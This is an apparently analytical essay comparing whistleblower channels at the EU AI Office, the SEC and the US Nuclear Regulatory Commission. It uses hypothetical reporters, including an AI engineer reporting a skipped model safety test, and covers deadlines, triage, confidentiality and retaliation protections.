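The Berlin colleague can also write directly to the AI Office, which opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. Pingen reports that the office has committed to confirm receipt within seven working days, to tell him within fourteen working days (about three weeks) whether it is competent to handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Article 11 sets no fixed deadline for the decision on competence. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the office refers cases outside its remit to channels in the member states.

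For the first eight months, people who used the tool could rely on this timetable but not on automatic protection from retaliation under the Directive. Article 87 of the AI Act closed most of that gap on 2 August 2026. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, says the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Before that date, an AI whistleblower had to show that the report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy. AIWI argued that the whole AI Act already qualified as product safety law, an argument whistleblowers have not needed since August.

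The Berlin colleague still faces difficulties because protection works largely through national statutes. The Commission's 2024 review found that several states had failed to include EU acts added to the Directive's annex. An employer in a state with an outdated list could argue that national law does not cover the AI Act. The review also found that some states had not explicitly protected people who report to EU institutions, although Article 6 of the Directive entitles them to the same protection as people who report to national authorities.

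The third difficulty concerns the content of his report. Koivula and Koch expected it to remain unclear, even after August 2026, whether the law protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. The skipped test is such a case, because the company gave the model to its own programmers. He needs reasonable grounds to believe that he is reporting a breach within the Directive's scope, so it would help him to identify a duty in the AI Act that skipping the test may violate, as well as the promise in the company's framework.

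### Whether Article 11 binds the AI Office

Article 87 might seem to make the AI Office's timetable legally binding. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly, without national statutes, and Article 87 extends the Directive to "reporting" as well as to protection. There is also a practical argument for this reading. If only national authorities have to meet the deadlines in Article 11, employees of general-purpose model providers have a legal right to a timely answer from bodies that cannot deal with the problem, but not from the AI Office, which can.

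The wording of the Directive suggests that its deadlines do not bind EU bodies. Article 11 requires member states to ensure that "competent authorities" acknowledge reports, follow them up and give feedback. Article 5 limits that term to national authorities, and Article 29 addresses the whole Directive to the member states. The drafters considered EU bodies, since Article 6 protects people who report to them and Article 11 provides for sending them information, but neither article gives those bodies a deadline. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive without changing its definitions.

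The second reading is stronger, so the office has promised to meet the timetable but is not legally bound to. Its confidentiality standards are also voluntary. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* states that the office "commits itself" to a high standard of confidentiality, and according to AIWI, no EU-level body had accepted these standards before. The duty to provide adequate resources does not apply to the office either. The office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Article 11 would not prevent the Commission from moving the three who receive reports to other work.

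The distinction matters most if the office does not answer. Article 15 protects someone who goes public after reporting externally under the Directive's chapter on national authorities. If the Berlin colleague has written only to the AI Office, his employer can argue that he never made such a report and that no legal deadline has expired. He can reply that Article 6 protects people who report to EU bodies under "the same conditions" as people who report externally, and that these must include the right to go public after an inadequate response. His argument is reasonable, but he can avoid relying on it by also sending the report to the German authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection.

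### Complaint channels that resemble the whistleblower tool

The AI Office also runs a complaint tool under Article 85 of the AI Act, and a whistleblower who confuses it with the whistleblower channel could lose both anonymity and time. Any person or organisation may use the complaint tool, even without a professional connection to the company, but complainants must identify themselves. The tool covers only AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the obligations of general-purpose model providers. A complaint about the skipped test would therefore probably be rejected at the first check, after the colleague had given his name.

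Complainants receive a reference number, and the office promises to tell them if their complaint falls outside its remit. It may refer a complaint to a national authority with the complainant's consent. The Commission's description of the complaint tool includes no deadline for feedback.

A third channel, under Article 89, accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, but only from companies that build products on another provider's model. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that these complainants must identify themselves and that the company they complain about can get access to the file to defend itself. That may be acceptable to a business with a contractual dispute but would be dangerous for an employee.

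The Commission's page for the whistleblower tool gives no figures on its use, and the annual statistics that member states are to supply under the Directive cover only reports to national authorities. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from either source how many people have written to the AI Office, or how often it has answered within fourteen working days.

### A report filed on Monday 7 September 2026

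Suppose the Berlin colleague sends his report to a German authority and the AI Office on the same Monday. The table shows the latest dates under each timetable, not counting the day of arrival and assuming that each body acknowledges the report on the last permitted day.

| Step | National authority under Article 11 | AI Office under its own timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Monday 14 September 2026 | Wednesday 16 September 2026 |
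| Decision on competence | No fixed date | Friday 25 September 2026 |
| Feedback, normal limit | 7 December 2026, or 14 December if the period starts with the acknowledgment | 7 December 2026, or 16 December if the period starts with the confirmation |
| Feedback, extended limit | 7 March 2027, or 14 March | 7 March 2027, or 16 March |

A national authority must confirm that it has received a report within seven days of receiving it, including weekends. The AI Office counts working days, so its confirmation may come two days later.

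Article 11 allows three months for feedback but does not specify when they begin. For companies' internal channels, Article 9 starts the three months at the acknowledgment or, if the company sends none, at the end of the seven days allowed for it. If national authorities follow that model, the colleague's three months end on 14 December. They end a week earlier if the period starts when the authority receives the report. A national statute can specify the starting date.

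Pingen also does not specify when the AI Office's later deadlines start to run. In the table, the fourteen working days run from the report's arrival. If they ran instead from a confirmation on 16 September, the decision on competence would not be due until Tuesday 6 October.

A week's difference in the deadline could matter a great deal to someone who plans to go public. If the colleague published the test calendar on 8 December, the company could argue that the authority had six days left, or that the case justified a six-month deadline. His position would be much safer if he waited until after 16 March 2027 and neither body had taken appropriate action. By then, a model that the company gave its programmers in March 2026 would have been in use for a year.

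## How the SEC sorts tens of thousands of tips

The SEC does not promise whistleblowers a timetable like the AI Office's, and most of them never learn what happened to their report. But it has spent fifteen years building a system to sort the tens of thousands of reports it receives.

### The form and the database

Most tips start on the SEC's website, with a form that takes about half an hour. The sender must name at least one person, company, website or social media account and describe the alleged wrongdoing, according to the SEC's *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020). She must also state whether she is filing under the whistleblower programme. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024) advises people to answer yes even if they don't want money, because the programme also provides extra confidentiality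 protections. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous and still be eligible for an award must have a lawyer complete the form, according to the SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024).

When the whistleblower submits the form online, the website immediately returns a submission number, which serves as her acknowledgment. Article 11, by contrast, gives European authorities seven days to acknowledge a report. People who mail or fax a paper form to the SEC don't get this confirmation, but few people use paper. PolicyRisk's *SEC Refines Online System for Reporting Financial Tips* (2025) puts the yearly total at around 35,000 online submissions and 170 on paper.

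The tip then enters the TCR database, which the Office of Market Intelligence runs within the SEC's Division of Enforcement. Before that office existed, tips arrived by email, through stock exchanges and by phone to any of the SEC's thousands of employees. The division had no sophisticated system for collecting and monitoring them, according to Compliance Week. The SEC first developed the database in 2011, a little over two years after Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed. The agency had received repeated warnings about that fraud.

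With a single database, an investigator can find two tips about one company even if they came years apart and by different routes. Staff also record their research, findings and decision on each tip, so a supervisor can later see who closed it and why. The drawback is that every type of internal user can search and view the records, although the SEC can restrict access to sensitive notes and documents.

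### What the first readers look for

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco also writes to the SEC. Skipping a test is not in itself a securities violation, but her company made investors the same promise about testing that it made in its safety framework. She names the company, describes the false statement, and attaches the test calendar and the manager's message.

Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual*, which the agency revised in February 2026, staff first assess a complaint for "apparent reliability, detail, and potential violations of the federal securities laws". They research the tip, write down their findings, and either close it with a recommendation for no further action or assign it to another office. Staff there examine it in more detail before any investigation begins, and they can close it too.

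Lawyers who represent whistleblowers usually say the test is whether a tip is specific, credible and timely. A specific tip names people, dates and documents. A timely one arrives while investigators can still collect evidence and before the legal time limit for a case runs out. The manual's phrase is "credible, probative, and substantive". Akin's *Redline 2017 Version SEC Enforcement Manual and 2026 Version SEC Enforcement Manual* (2026) shows that the 2017 edition asked whether complaints were "serious and substantial". The older words describe the size of the problem, while "probative" concerns how far the information helps to prove it. On paper, this change favours a well-documented minor fraud over a grave danger with thin evidence.

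The engineer's documents make her tip specific and credible. Whether it is substantive depends on whether investors would care about one missing test.

At least two SEC attorneys evaluated each tip, according to a 2018 law firm article in the National Law Review. The SEC received roughly 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, but its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not say how many people read them. If two lawyers each spent fifteen minutes on every one of 35,000 submissions, the reading would occupy about nine people full time, not counting the time needed to look up companies or call whistleblowers. Some of that reading would yield little, since two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, but someone still has to check whether either of them has sent something new.

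The 2026 manual also drops the 2017 edition's statement that staff carefully review every complaint. It encourages staff to search the database periodically for tips related to their cases but no longer requires it. These edits may matter less than they seem to, because the manual still tells staff to search for related tips before opening a new matter, and a passage on letters from Congress still describes careful review of complaints in general. Neither edition gave whistleblowers any enforceable rights.

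### Assignment, referral or no further action

A credible tip about something new usually goes to investigators at headquarters, in a regional office or in a specialised unit. If the SEC is already investigating the company, the tip generally goes to the team on that case. Staff forward tips that need other expertise to the relevant division, and they usually send tips about an investor's private financial dispute to the Office of Investor Education and Advocacy.

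The manual now says that complaints within another agency's jurisdiction "should be referred" there, while the 2017 version said only that they "may be". This could help the engineer if an SEC lawyer decides that nobody misled investors but notices that the company broke its own safety framework. The lawyer could then pass the tip to California's Attorney General, but should consult the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower before sharing anything that might identify the engineer. She may never hear about a referral, so she would do better to write to both agencies herself.

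Investigators who want to pursue a tip can open a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary stage that may become a full investigation. They must first consider whether the known facts show that an investigation could address a violation of securities law, and whether the matter would be the best use of the division's resources. A senior official must then approve it. The SEC calls the threshold low and tells staff not to let incomplete information deter them. But because staff must weigh resources, they can turn down a tip that is probably true if another looks more valuable.

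### A separate office for awards

The Office of the Whistleblower, also part of the Division of Enforcement, administers the award programme, is the public's point of contact for it, advises colleagues on protecting whistleblowers' identities and reports to Congress each year. It does not run the database or the sorting of tips.

The office does most of its work on awards after a case has ended. It posts a notice of each action that brought more than $1 million in sanctions, and people who think their information contributed can apply. The office then recommends an award or a denial, and the Commission issues the final order. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Commission awarded more than $60 million to 48 individuals and denied awards to 275.

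The SEC can deny an award because the claimant's information never reached enforcement staff or because they didn't use it. So when the Office of Market Intelligence closes a tip, the whistleblower usually loses her chance of an award. Even if she was right about the fraud and the first to report it, she could receive nothing when the SEC later builds a case from other evidence.

### Lawyers as a private filter

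An award is between 10% and 30% of the money that the SEC collects. If the engineer's tip led to a $5 million penalty and her company paid it, she would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million. She could reasonably hope for the higher figure because, since December 2020, the SEC has presumed a 30% award when the maximum award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the claimant has no negative factors, such as an unreasonable delay in reporting. If her lawyer charged a third of the award, the fee could reach $500,000.

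A lawyer who earns that fee only if the case succeeds has good reason to reject weak tips and work hard on strong ones. DiCello Levitt, a law firm that represents SEC whistleblowers, advertises that it regularly files 100-page submissions with supporting exhibits. It says this detail helps because the SEC has limited resources and receives so many tips. The firm is selling its services, but the argument is plausible. One whistleblower in the 2025 annual report helped staff understand complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. A submission that does some of this at the start leaves less work for the first person who reads it.

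Lawyers, however, tend to choose tips that are likely to bring in money. They earn no fee from a tip that leads only to a warning or a corrected disclosure, or from a large penalty that the company cannot pay. A lawyer may therefore prefer a routine accounting fraud to the engineer's report, even if the report concerns a much greater danger to the public.

### Whether representation makes staff more likely to act

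Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used freedom-of-information law to obtain records of the award programmes at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices derivatives markets. He then compared the results of different groups of whistleblowers and lawyers. The agencies gave nearly twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs* (2024). Lawyers who had already represented whistleblowers in the programmes appeared to do better than newcomers, and former SEC lawyers appeared to do better than nearly everyone, according to the version of *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. At the CFTC, clients of a single law firm received almost two-thirds of all the award money, according to the University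 of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022).

The advantage of having a lawyer could be much larger than two to one, depending on what share of tips lawyers sent. A represented tip was twice as likely to earn an award if lawyers sent half of all tips, and eight times as likely if they sent a fifth.

Even a large gap would not show that a lawyer's name on a tip makes staff act. Lawyers choose their clients, so their tips may have been better from the start. They also know how to claim an award, while someone without a lawyer may miss the notice and never apply. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so award data reveal little about tips that led to smaller cases. A researcher would have to compare similar tips at triage, with and without lawyers, to separate these explanations. The SEC could probably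 do this itself, since its database contains lawyers' contact details and the decision on each tip.

Platt (2022), in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, a summary of his working paper, calls the arrangement "outsourcing without oversight" and asks whether a small group of well-connected lawyers has captured the programme. His work also raises the concern that tips submitted by lawyers crowd out others. If investigators spend their limited hours on polished submissions from lawyers they know, an equally good tip from someone without a lawyer may be delayed or never investigated. An AI engineer on a high salary can probably find a lawyer, but a contractor who labels training data may not be able to.

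Whistleblower Network News, which defends the programme, replied that the records identified the lawyers for successful applicants in all but three cases, along with the decisions and the amounts or percentages awarded. It also objected that Platt's draft had not been peer reviewed. The records partly rebut the charge of secrecy, but naming the lawyers does not explain why some of them win so often. Lawyers may also help unrepresented people indirectly by turning away weak tips, which leaves the SEC with fewer to read unless the rejected clients send them anyway.

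### Why most whistleblowers hear nothing

The SEC contacts whistleblowers when it needs more information, and some meet its staff many times. Most others should expect no updates. The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* (2017) gives two main reasons for keeping investigations confidential. Publicity could damage an investigation and could harm people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. Staff therefore cannot disclose whether an investigation exists and generally cannot comment on what they have done with a tip.

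This policy covers closed tips because, if the SEC told people whenever it closed their tips, anyone who had not been notified could infer that their tip was still open. A whistleblower who holds a grudge or trades in the company's shares could exploit that information.

The argument is weaker for a message, sent to every whistleblower, that confirms only that someone has read the tip.

### Fewer staff and narrower priorities

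About 18% of the SEC's employees left during fiscal year 2025, according to *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) gives the same figure for the Division of Enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* reports that the agency had fewer forensic accountants and lawyers to examine company records, and that a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 halted much of its work for more than a month. Enforcement Director Margaret Ryan stepped down in March 2026 after about six months, and the SEC named David Woodcock to replace her in April, according to Covington's *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (2026).

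None of these figures counts the people who read tips separately. The losses probably matter most at the next stage, when a tip needs an investigator with time to pursue it. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, adds that the SEC consolidated field offices and disbanded some enforcement units. The firm, which has a financial interest in whistleblowers hiring lawyers, concludes that the agency needs early, usable information from insiders more than ever.

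The SEC's priorities have also changed. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to concentrate on fraud and harm to investors, and has distinguished cases of "genuine harm" from "benign or innocent actions". Enforcement leaders have encouraged staff to open cases that fit the stated priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The written tests for tips allow this, because a supervisor can decide that a tip outside the priorities is not the best use of resources. The change probably poses little risk to a whistleblower with evidence that somebody stole investors' savings, but it poses more to the engineer, whose company's shareholders may have lost nothing so far.

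The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Many of those cases would have begun before the departures, so the decline does not show that staff ignored more tips. Award figures are an even poorer guide to current tip handling, because they mostly reflect tips that staff read years earlier. The SEC granted no awards in the first three months of fiscal year 2026, according to Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), but by the end of the year it had made more than twice as many as in 2025, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

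Some of the lost capacity may return. The division advertised for attorneys, accountants and assistant directors in 2026 and set up a working group on fraud against ordinary investors, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

### The complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about agreements that OpenAI had asked employees to sign. The agreements allegedly required employees to waive their federal rights, Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported. The whistleblowers also objected that clauses against disparaging the company made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

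The complaint fell within securities law because SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including through a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI had deceived investors or that its models were dangerous. The rule applies to any person or company, so it covered OpenAI even though OpenAI had no publicly traded shares.

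This made the complaint much easier to sort than the engineer's tip would be. A securities lawyer can compare a contract with the rule without knowing anything about AI, and the whistleblowers had supplied the contracts. But the rule protects only people's ability to report to the SEC, so the agency could have upheld every allegation without examining any AI models.

On 1 July the whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, asking the agency to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review the company's apparent efforts to comply with SEC rules. The office of Senator Charles Grassley, who later proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, gave the letter to reporters. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, legally protected whistleblowers had provided it to his office.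 On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concerned that the agreements might be stifling employees' disclosures to regulators.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. Grassley could have asked the SEC himself, but under both the 2017 and 2026 editions of its manual, staff must not reveal whether they have begun an investigation, even to members of Congress.

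## How the NRC handles each safety allegation

The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the current text of Management Directive 8.8, normally requires staff to reach a conclusion on every concern they accept and to write to the worker who raised it. The SEC, by contrast, can close a tip without telling the person who sent it.

Suppose a maintenance technician at a nuclear plant notices that nobody ran the monthly test of an emergency diesel generator, which would power the cooling pumps if the plant lost grid power. He tells his supervisor, who does nothing. On Monday 11 January 2027, he tells an NRC inspector who works at the plant.

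His complaint about the supervisor matters because, if the company had already logged the missed test in its own system for correcting problems, the NRC would not treat the missed test as an allegation unless he could explain why the company was handling it badly.

### From the inspector to the review board

The inspector cannot keep the conversation private, because the NRC accepts no information off the record. She should write down the concern and send it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days, by Saturday 16 January. The inspector should keep no copy once the coordinator has it. Any employee may hear a concern like this, so the NRC trains all new staff to recognise one, normally within 30 days of starting work. Staff may also find allegations in newspapers or on social media.

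The directive sets no minimum level of seriousness, and a concern need not describe a violation. For example, the NRC treats a report that workers at a plant are afraid to raise safety problems as an allegation, even though no regulation forbids such an atmosphere and the agency could not issue a notice of violation. LawAI worried that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate over dangers that break no law. The NRC's staff evaluate such a danger first and then work out what they can do about it.

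Some subjects fall outside the process. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles ordinary workplace accidents. Under agreements with the NRC, state regulators oversee many hospitals and other users of radioactive material, and the NRC passes concerns about them to the state. Most people who raise these concerns agree to deal with the state directly. If a worker does not want the state to know who he is, the NRC passes on his concern without his name, and he must contact the state himself if he wants a reply.

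The coordinator brings the technician's concern to an Allegation Review Board, normally within 30 calendar days of the agency receiving it, in this case by Wednesday 10 February. The board has at least three members: a senior manager as chair, the coordinator, and another responsible person from the office handling the case. They judge how much the concern matters for safety, decide who will examine it and how, and estimate when the work will be finished. The chair makes the final decision. The minutes must record the board's reasons, including its reasons if it decides that a missed generator test deserves little attention.

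Until the board meets, staff generally do not check whether an allegation is true or discuss it with the company. The delay keeps an inspector from alerting the wrong manager, but an ordinary concern can wait a month before anyone starts to examine it.

If the technician adds that a manager signed the test sheet knowing the test had not happened, the allegation becomes one of "wrongdoing", the NRC's term for a violation that is deliberate or results from careless disregard of the rules. An investigator and a lawyer should then attend the board meeting, or review the board's decisions afterwards if they cannot. Staff draft a notice of violation at or soon after the first meeting, which forces them to identify the regulation the manager may have broken. If the board wants an investigation, it gives the case a high, normal or low priority. Investigators spend up to 90 days on preliminary work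 and then set a completion date if they continue. They report substantiated cases to the Department of Justice, which may prosecute.

### The first letter

If the NRC knows who the technician is, it normally sends him an acknowledgment within 30 days of receiving his concern. European authorities have seven days, but their acknowledgment only has to confirm that the report arrived. The NRC's letter must restate his concerns. It also explains the limits on protecting his identity, lists people he can contact, and tells him if the agency is considering asking the plant's operator for information.

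The restatement gives him a chance to correct mistakes. If the coordinator has written that the test was late, he can reply that it never took place, before an inspector spends weeks on the wrong question. The restatement is worth waiting for, although an agency could confirm receipt on the first day and send the fuller letter later.

Some people leave contact details but ask the NRC not to use them. Staff try to change their minds, or at least persuade them to accept a letter at the end of the process. If they still refuse, the agency sends nothing, so that they will be willing to report another concern.

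### When the danger cannot wait

The NRC has a faster process for an "overriding safety issue", meaning an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. For example, the technician might report that the generator has failed and that its backup has been taken apart.

The inspector's supervisor and the coordinator look for this kind of danger as soon as they receive a concern. If they find it, they brief NRC managers, who can order immediate action and contact the operator before a board meets. A board then meets as soon as practicable to confirm what the managers did and plan the remaining work. The managers' discussion can count as the board's first meeting if those who made the decision would have been the board's members and they approved a plan for evaluating the concern.

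Staff normally telephone the operator and confirm the problem in writing. They try to tell the technician what they are doing but do not wait for his opinion. He may have to accept a greater risk that his employer will identify him, because only the operator can repair the generator that night.

### Asking the operator to examine the concern

In less urgent cases, too, the NRC often asks the operator first. It sends a *request for information*, describing the concern and asking for a written report on whether it is valid. Staff should use these requests "whenever possible and appropriate".

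The NRC gives two main reasons for asking a plant's operator to look into an allegation. The operator has primary responsibility for running the plant safely, and it can act quickly because it has the people, equipment and documents at hand. The agency also learns from the exchange how the company treats its employees' concerns, and the company may learn something about its own safety culture.

Four conditions normally rule out a request. Staff should not send one if they cannot describe the concern in enough detail without revealing who raised it, unless the whistleblower understands that risk and does not object. They also should not send one if the operator could use what it learns to compromise an inspection or a wrongdoing investigation, or if the allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would normally receive the request, because an independent answer is then unlikely.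 The fourth condition is that the information came from another federal or state agency that refuses to let the NRC share it. An overriding safety issue can justify a request despite any of these conditions.

Even when none of these conditions applies, the board considers the whistleblower's view, the plant's history of allegations and the quality of the operator's earlier answers.

In its request, the NRC asks the company to explain how it chose qualified and independent reviewers. If the reviewers interview workers or examine samples of records, the company should justify how many it chose and provide the basis for its interview questions. For example, a company that checked one month of generator tests would have to explain why one month was enough. The company should also report any sign that someone violated an NRC requirement.

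NRC staff then review the answer and should verify some of it by other means. They can confirm that the procedures and calculations the company cites exist and apply to the case, look at recent inspection results in the same area, or do their own inspection. For the missed test, an inspector could compare the signed test sheet with the generator's record of running hours. The directive also counts follow-up questions to the company as verification, though staff who did only that would still be relying entirely on the company's account. If the company's review is not thorough, staff can ask the company to do more or examine the concern themselves.

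### The objection that operators investigate themselves

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, criticized this practice in a 2009 letter to the NRC. Under the policy at the time, staff were to refer "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response". POGO wanted "many" changed to "few", with an exception for immediate dangers.

POGO argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management's failures, and said it knew of operators that had suppressed the results of their inquiries. It pointed out that people usually go to the NRC because they have already tried their employer or are afraid of it. Unlike an operator, the NRC can compel testimony and documents. POGO added that many security guards believed the agency was under the operators' influence, and that independent investigations would help change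 their minds. It acknowledged that its proposal would require more staff and money.

The directive offers a defence against POGO's criticism, though it does not name POGO. The NRC no longer describes itself as referring allegations to operators for "action and response". It asks them for information and decides for itself whether the concern is valid. The four conditions exclude some of the worst conflicts of interest, and the operator's answer is supposed to be only part of the evidence.

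This defence is fairly good for a concern like the technician's, because an inspector can still check physical records of whether a generator ran after the company has answered. It is weaker when the evidence is people's behaviour. POGO's example was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where guards slept on duty. The whistleblower had advised the NRC to make a surprise inspection, and the agency chose not to. A letter asking a company whether its guards are asleep is likely to prompt it to keep them awake. The condition about compromising an inspection could cover such a case today, but only if the board recognises the problem before it writes to the company.

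The rules also allow less obvious conflicts of interest. They generally bar a request when the allegation is against senior managers, but a middle manager who skipped a test may have friends among the people who review the allegation. The NRC depends on the company to describe how independent those reviewers are.

### Old cases, closure and disputes

If the technician's concern is still open after six months, the board should meet again, around 11 July 2027, and then about every four months. It can skip these meetings when all that remains is a wrongdoing or retaliation case with no open technical question, or when a technical question is waiting for another government agency. Managers discuss the progress of older wrongdoing investigations separately. The board's repeated meetings make it less likely that a case will sit untouched because the one engineer assigned to it is busy.

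Staff should normally send the technician a status letter at least every 180 days, the first by 10 July. They need not send one if they expect to close the case within two weeks. If the case involves wrongdoing, they write only that the review is in progress.

Staff may not close an allegation until they have decided whether each concern in it is valid, or until the board and the coordinator agree that they have too little information to decide. Staff must describe how far they looked into each concern, and their branch chief must accept the reasons for closing the allegation. The *closure letter* then sets out the facts, the NRC's evaluation and its conclusion on every concern. If the operator supplied information, the letter should describe the operator's work and the NRC's own checks separately, so that a whistleblower who distrusts his employer can see whether the NRC checked the concern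 itself.

The NRC may agree with a worker about the facts and still not substantiate his concern. For example, he may correctly report that nobody ran a test in January, but the plant's rules may have allowed the company to run it in February. The NRC's letter to him should confirm that he was right about January and explain why the agency found no safety problem or violation.

Letters about security concerns give less information. If a guard reports a weakness that could exist at many plants, the letter repeats the concern but doesn't describe the evaluation or its result. The NRC is trying to keep useful information from attackers, but the guard may never learn whether he was right. In wrongdoing cases that may lead to enforcement, the whistleblower normally learns the result only after the NRC has informed the company.

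A whistleblower who disagrees with the letter can write back. Staff compare his objections with what they sent him, and a board must meet again so senior managers can decide whether to do more. The NRC normally replies within 30 days. If it needs longer, or if he has raised something new, it should first acknowledge his letter and tell him a further answer is coming.

This is a better remedy than an SEC whistleblower has, but the complaint goes to the same office that closed the case. The directive creates no right of appeal to an independent body. The NRC's inspector general can investigate staff misconduct or programme mismanagement, but an honest disagreement about a generator would not usually involve either.

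### Early mediation for retaliation claims

If the operator demotes the technician after he speaks to the inspector, the technician has a second allegation. The board, with legal advice, first decides whether his account supports a reasonable inference of retaliation. He must provide facts indicating that he raised a safety concern or did something else the law protects, that his employer took action against him, that the people responsible knew what he had done, and that they acted at least partly because of it.

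The NRC then normally offers mediation before it investigates. If both sides agree, a neutral mediator tries to help them settle within 90 days. This may suit the technician because his employer can agree to give him back his job and lost pay, which the NRC tells workers it has no power to do.

If the technician and his employer settle, NRC lawyers check that the agreement does not unlawfully restrict him from reporting concerns. The agency then drops the retaliation case without investigating or taking enforcement action. POGO complained in 2009 that some whistleblowers had chosen mediation without understanding this. A settlement may be the best outcome for the technician, but it means the NRC makes no finding on whether the company punished him, which his colleagues might want to know before reporting concerns themselves. If mediation fails or the employer ignores the offer, the case goes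 to investigators.

The NRC still evaluates the missed generator test as a separate matter if the technician indicates that the company has not dealt with it adequately.

He can also try to get his job back through the Department of Labor, but he must file within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it, and mediation does not pause that deadline. If he waits 60 days to tell the NRC, receives its offer 30 days later and spends the full 90 days in mediation, the deadline falls on the day mediation ends. The acknowledgment letter must warn him about this.

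A worker who fears retaliation can ask for help before it happens. If the fear is credible and the worker agrees to be named, NRC managers may tell the operator's senior management that the NRC knows about the risk and will be watching.

### The Millstone affair

In the mid-1990s, the NRC had to examine how both it and a company had treated whistleblowers. Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. One of its engineers, George Galatis, objected that the company was breaching Unit 1's licence by moving all of the reactor's fuel into the storage pool at once during refuelling. He petitioned the NRC in August 1995.

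That December, the NRC told Northeast Utilities that it would review how both the company and the NRC's own staff had handled employees' concerns at the site (NRC, 1996). All three reactors were shut by the following spring. In July 1996, the inspector general issued a report on the agency's handling of the refuelling issue, according to an archived NRC list. In October, the NRC ordered the company to bring in an independent organisation to oversee how it dealt with employees' concerns.

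The NRC issued several policies around the time of the Millstone affair. It approved a version of Directive 8.8 on 1 May 1996, according to a draft revision circulated by Lohaus, then head of its Office of State and Tribal Programs. Later that month, it published policy statements on workers' freedom to raise concerns and on protecting their identities. Millstone was not the only cause, since the agency had already finished reassessing its whistleblower protections in January 1994, but it made the subject much harder to treat as paperwork.

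Millstone also showed why an agency should look for patterns across reports. The NRC received more allegations about it than about any other plant in the first eight months of fiscal year 1996, and then analysed four other plants with high numbers (NRC, 1997). When allegations about a plant rise sharply, the agency looks for an underlying reason such as a poor safety culture, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. Under the current directive, inspectors also learn about open allegations and past trends at the plants they visit. If several workers at one company fear retaliation, the NRC can inspect, survey the workforce or send the company a "chilling effect letter" about whether workers feel free to raise concerns.

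The retaliation cases took longer. The NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999) reports that in March 1999 a review team was still re-examining three investigations of alleged discrimination at the site and drawing lessons from them.

### The reorganisation of 2026

The NRC has changed its structure since the January 2024 directive. At the end of 2025, the Office of Enforcement still developed the policy on allegations and had a central team that processed them for headquarters, according to the NRC's *Enforcement* page. The agency has also replaced its system for tracking enforcement cases with the Allegation, Resolution, Investigation, and Enforcement System, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2025). A shared system could help staff notice when an allegation and an enforcement case concern the same manager.

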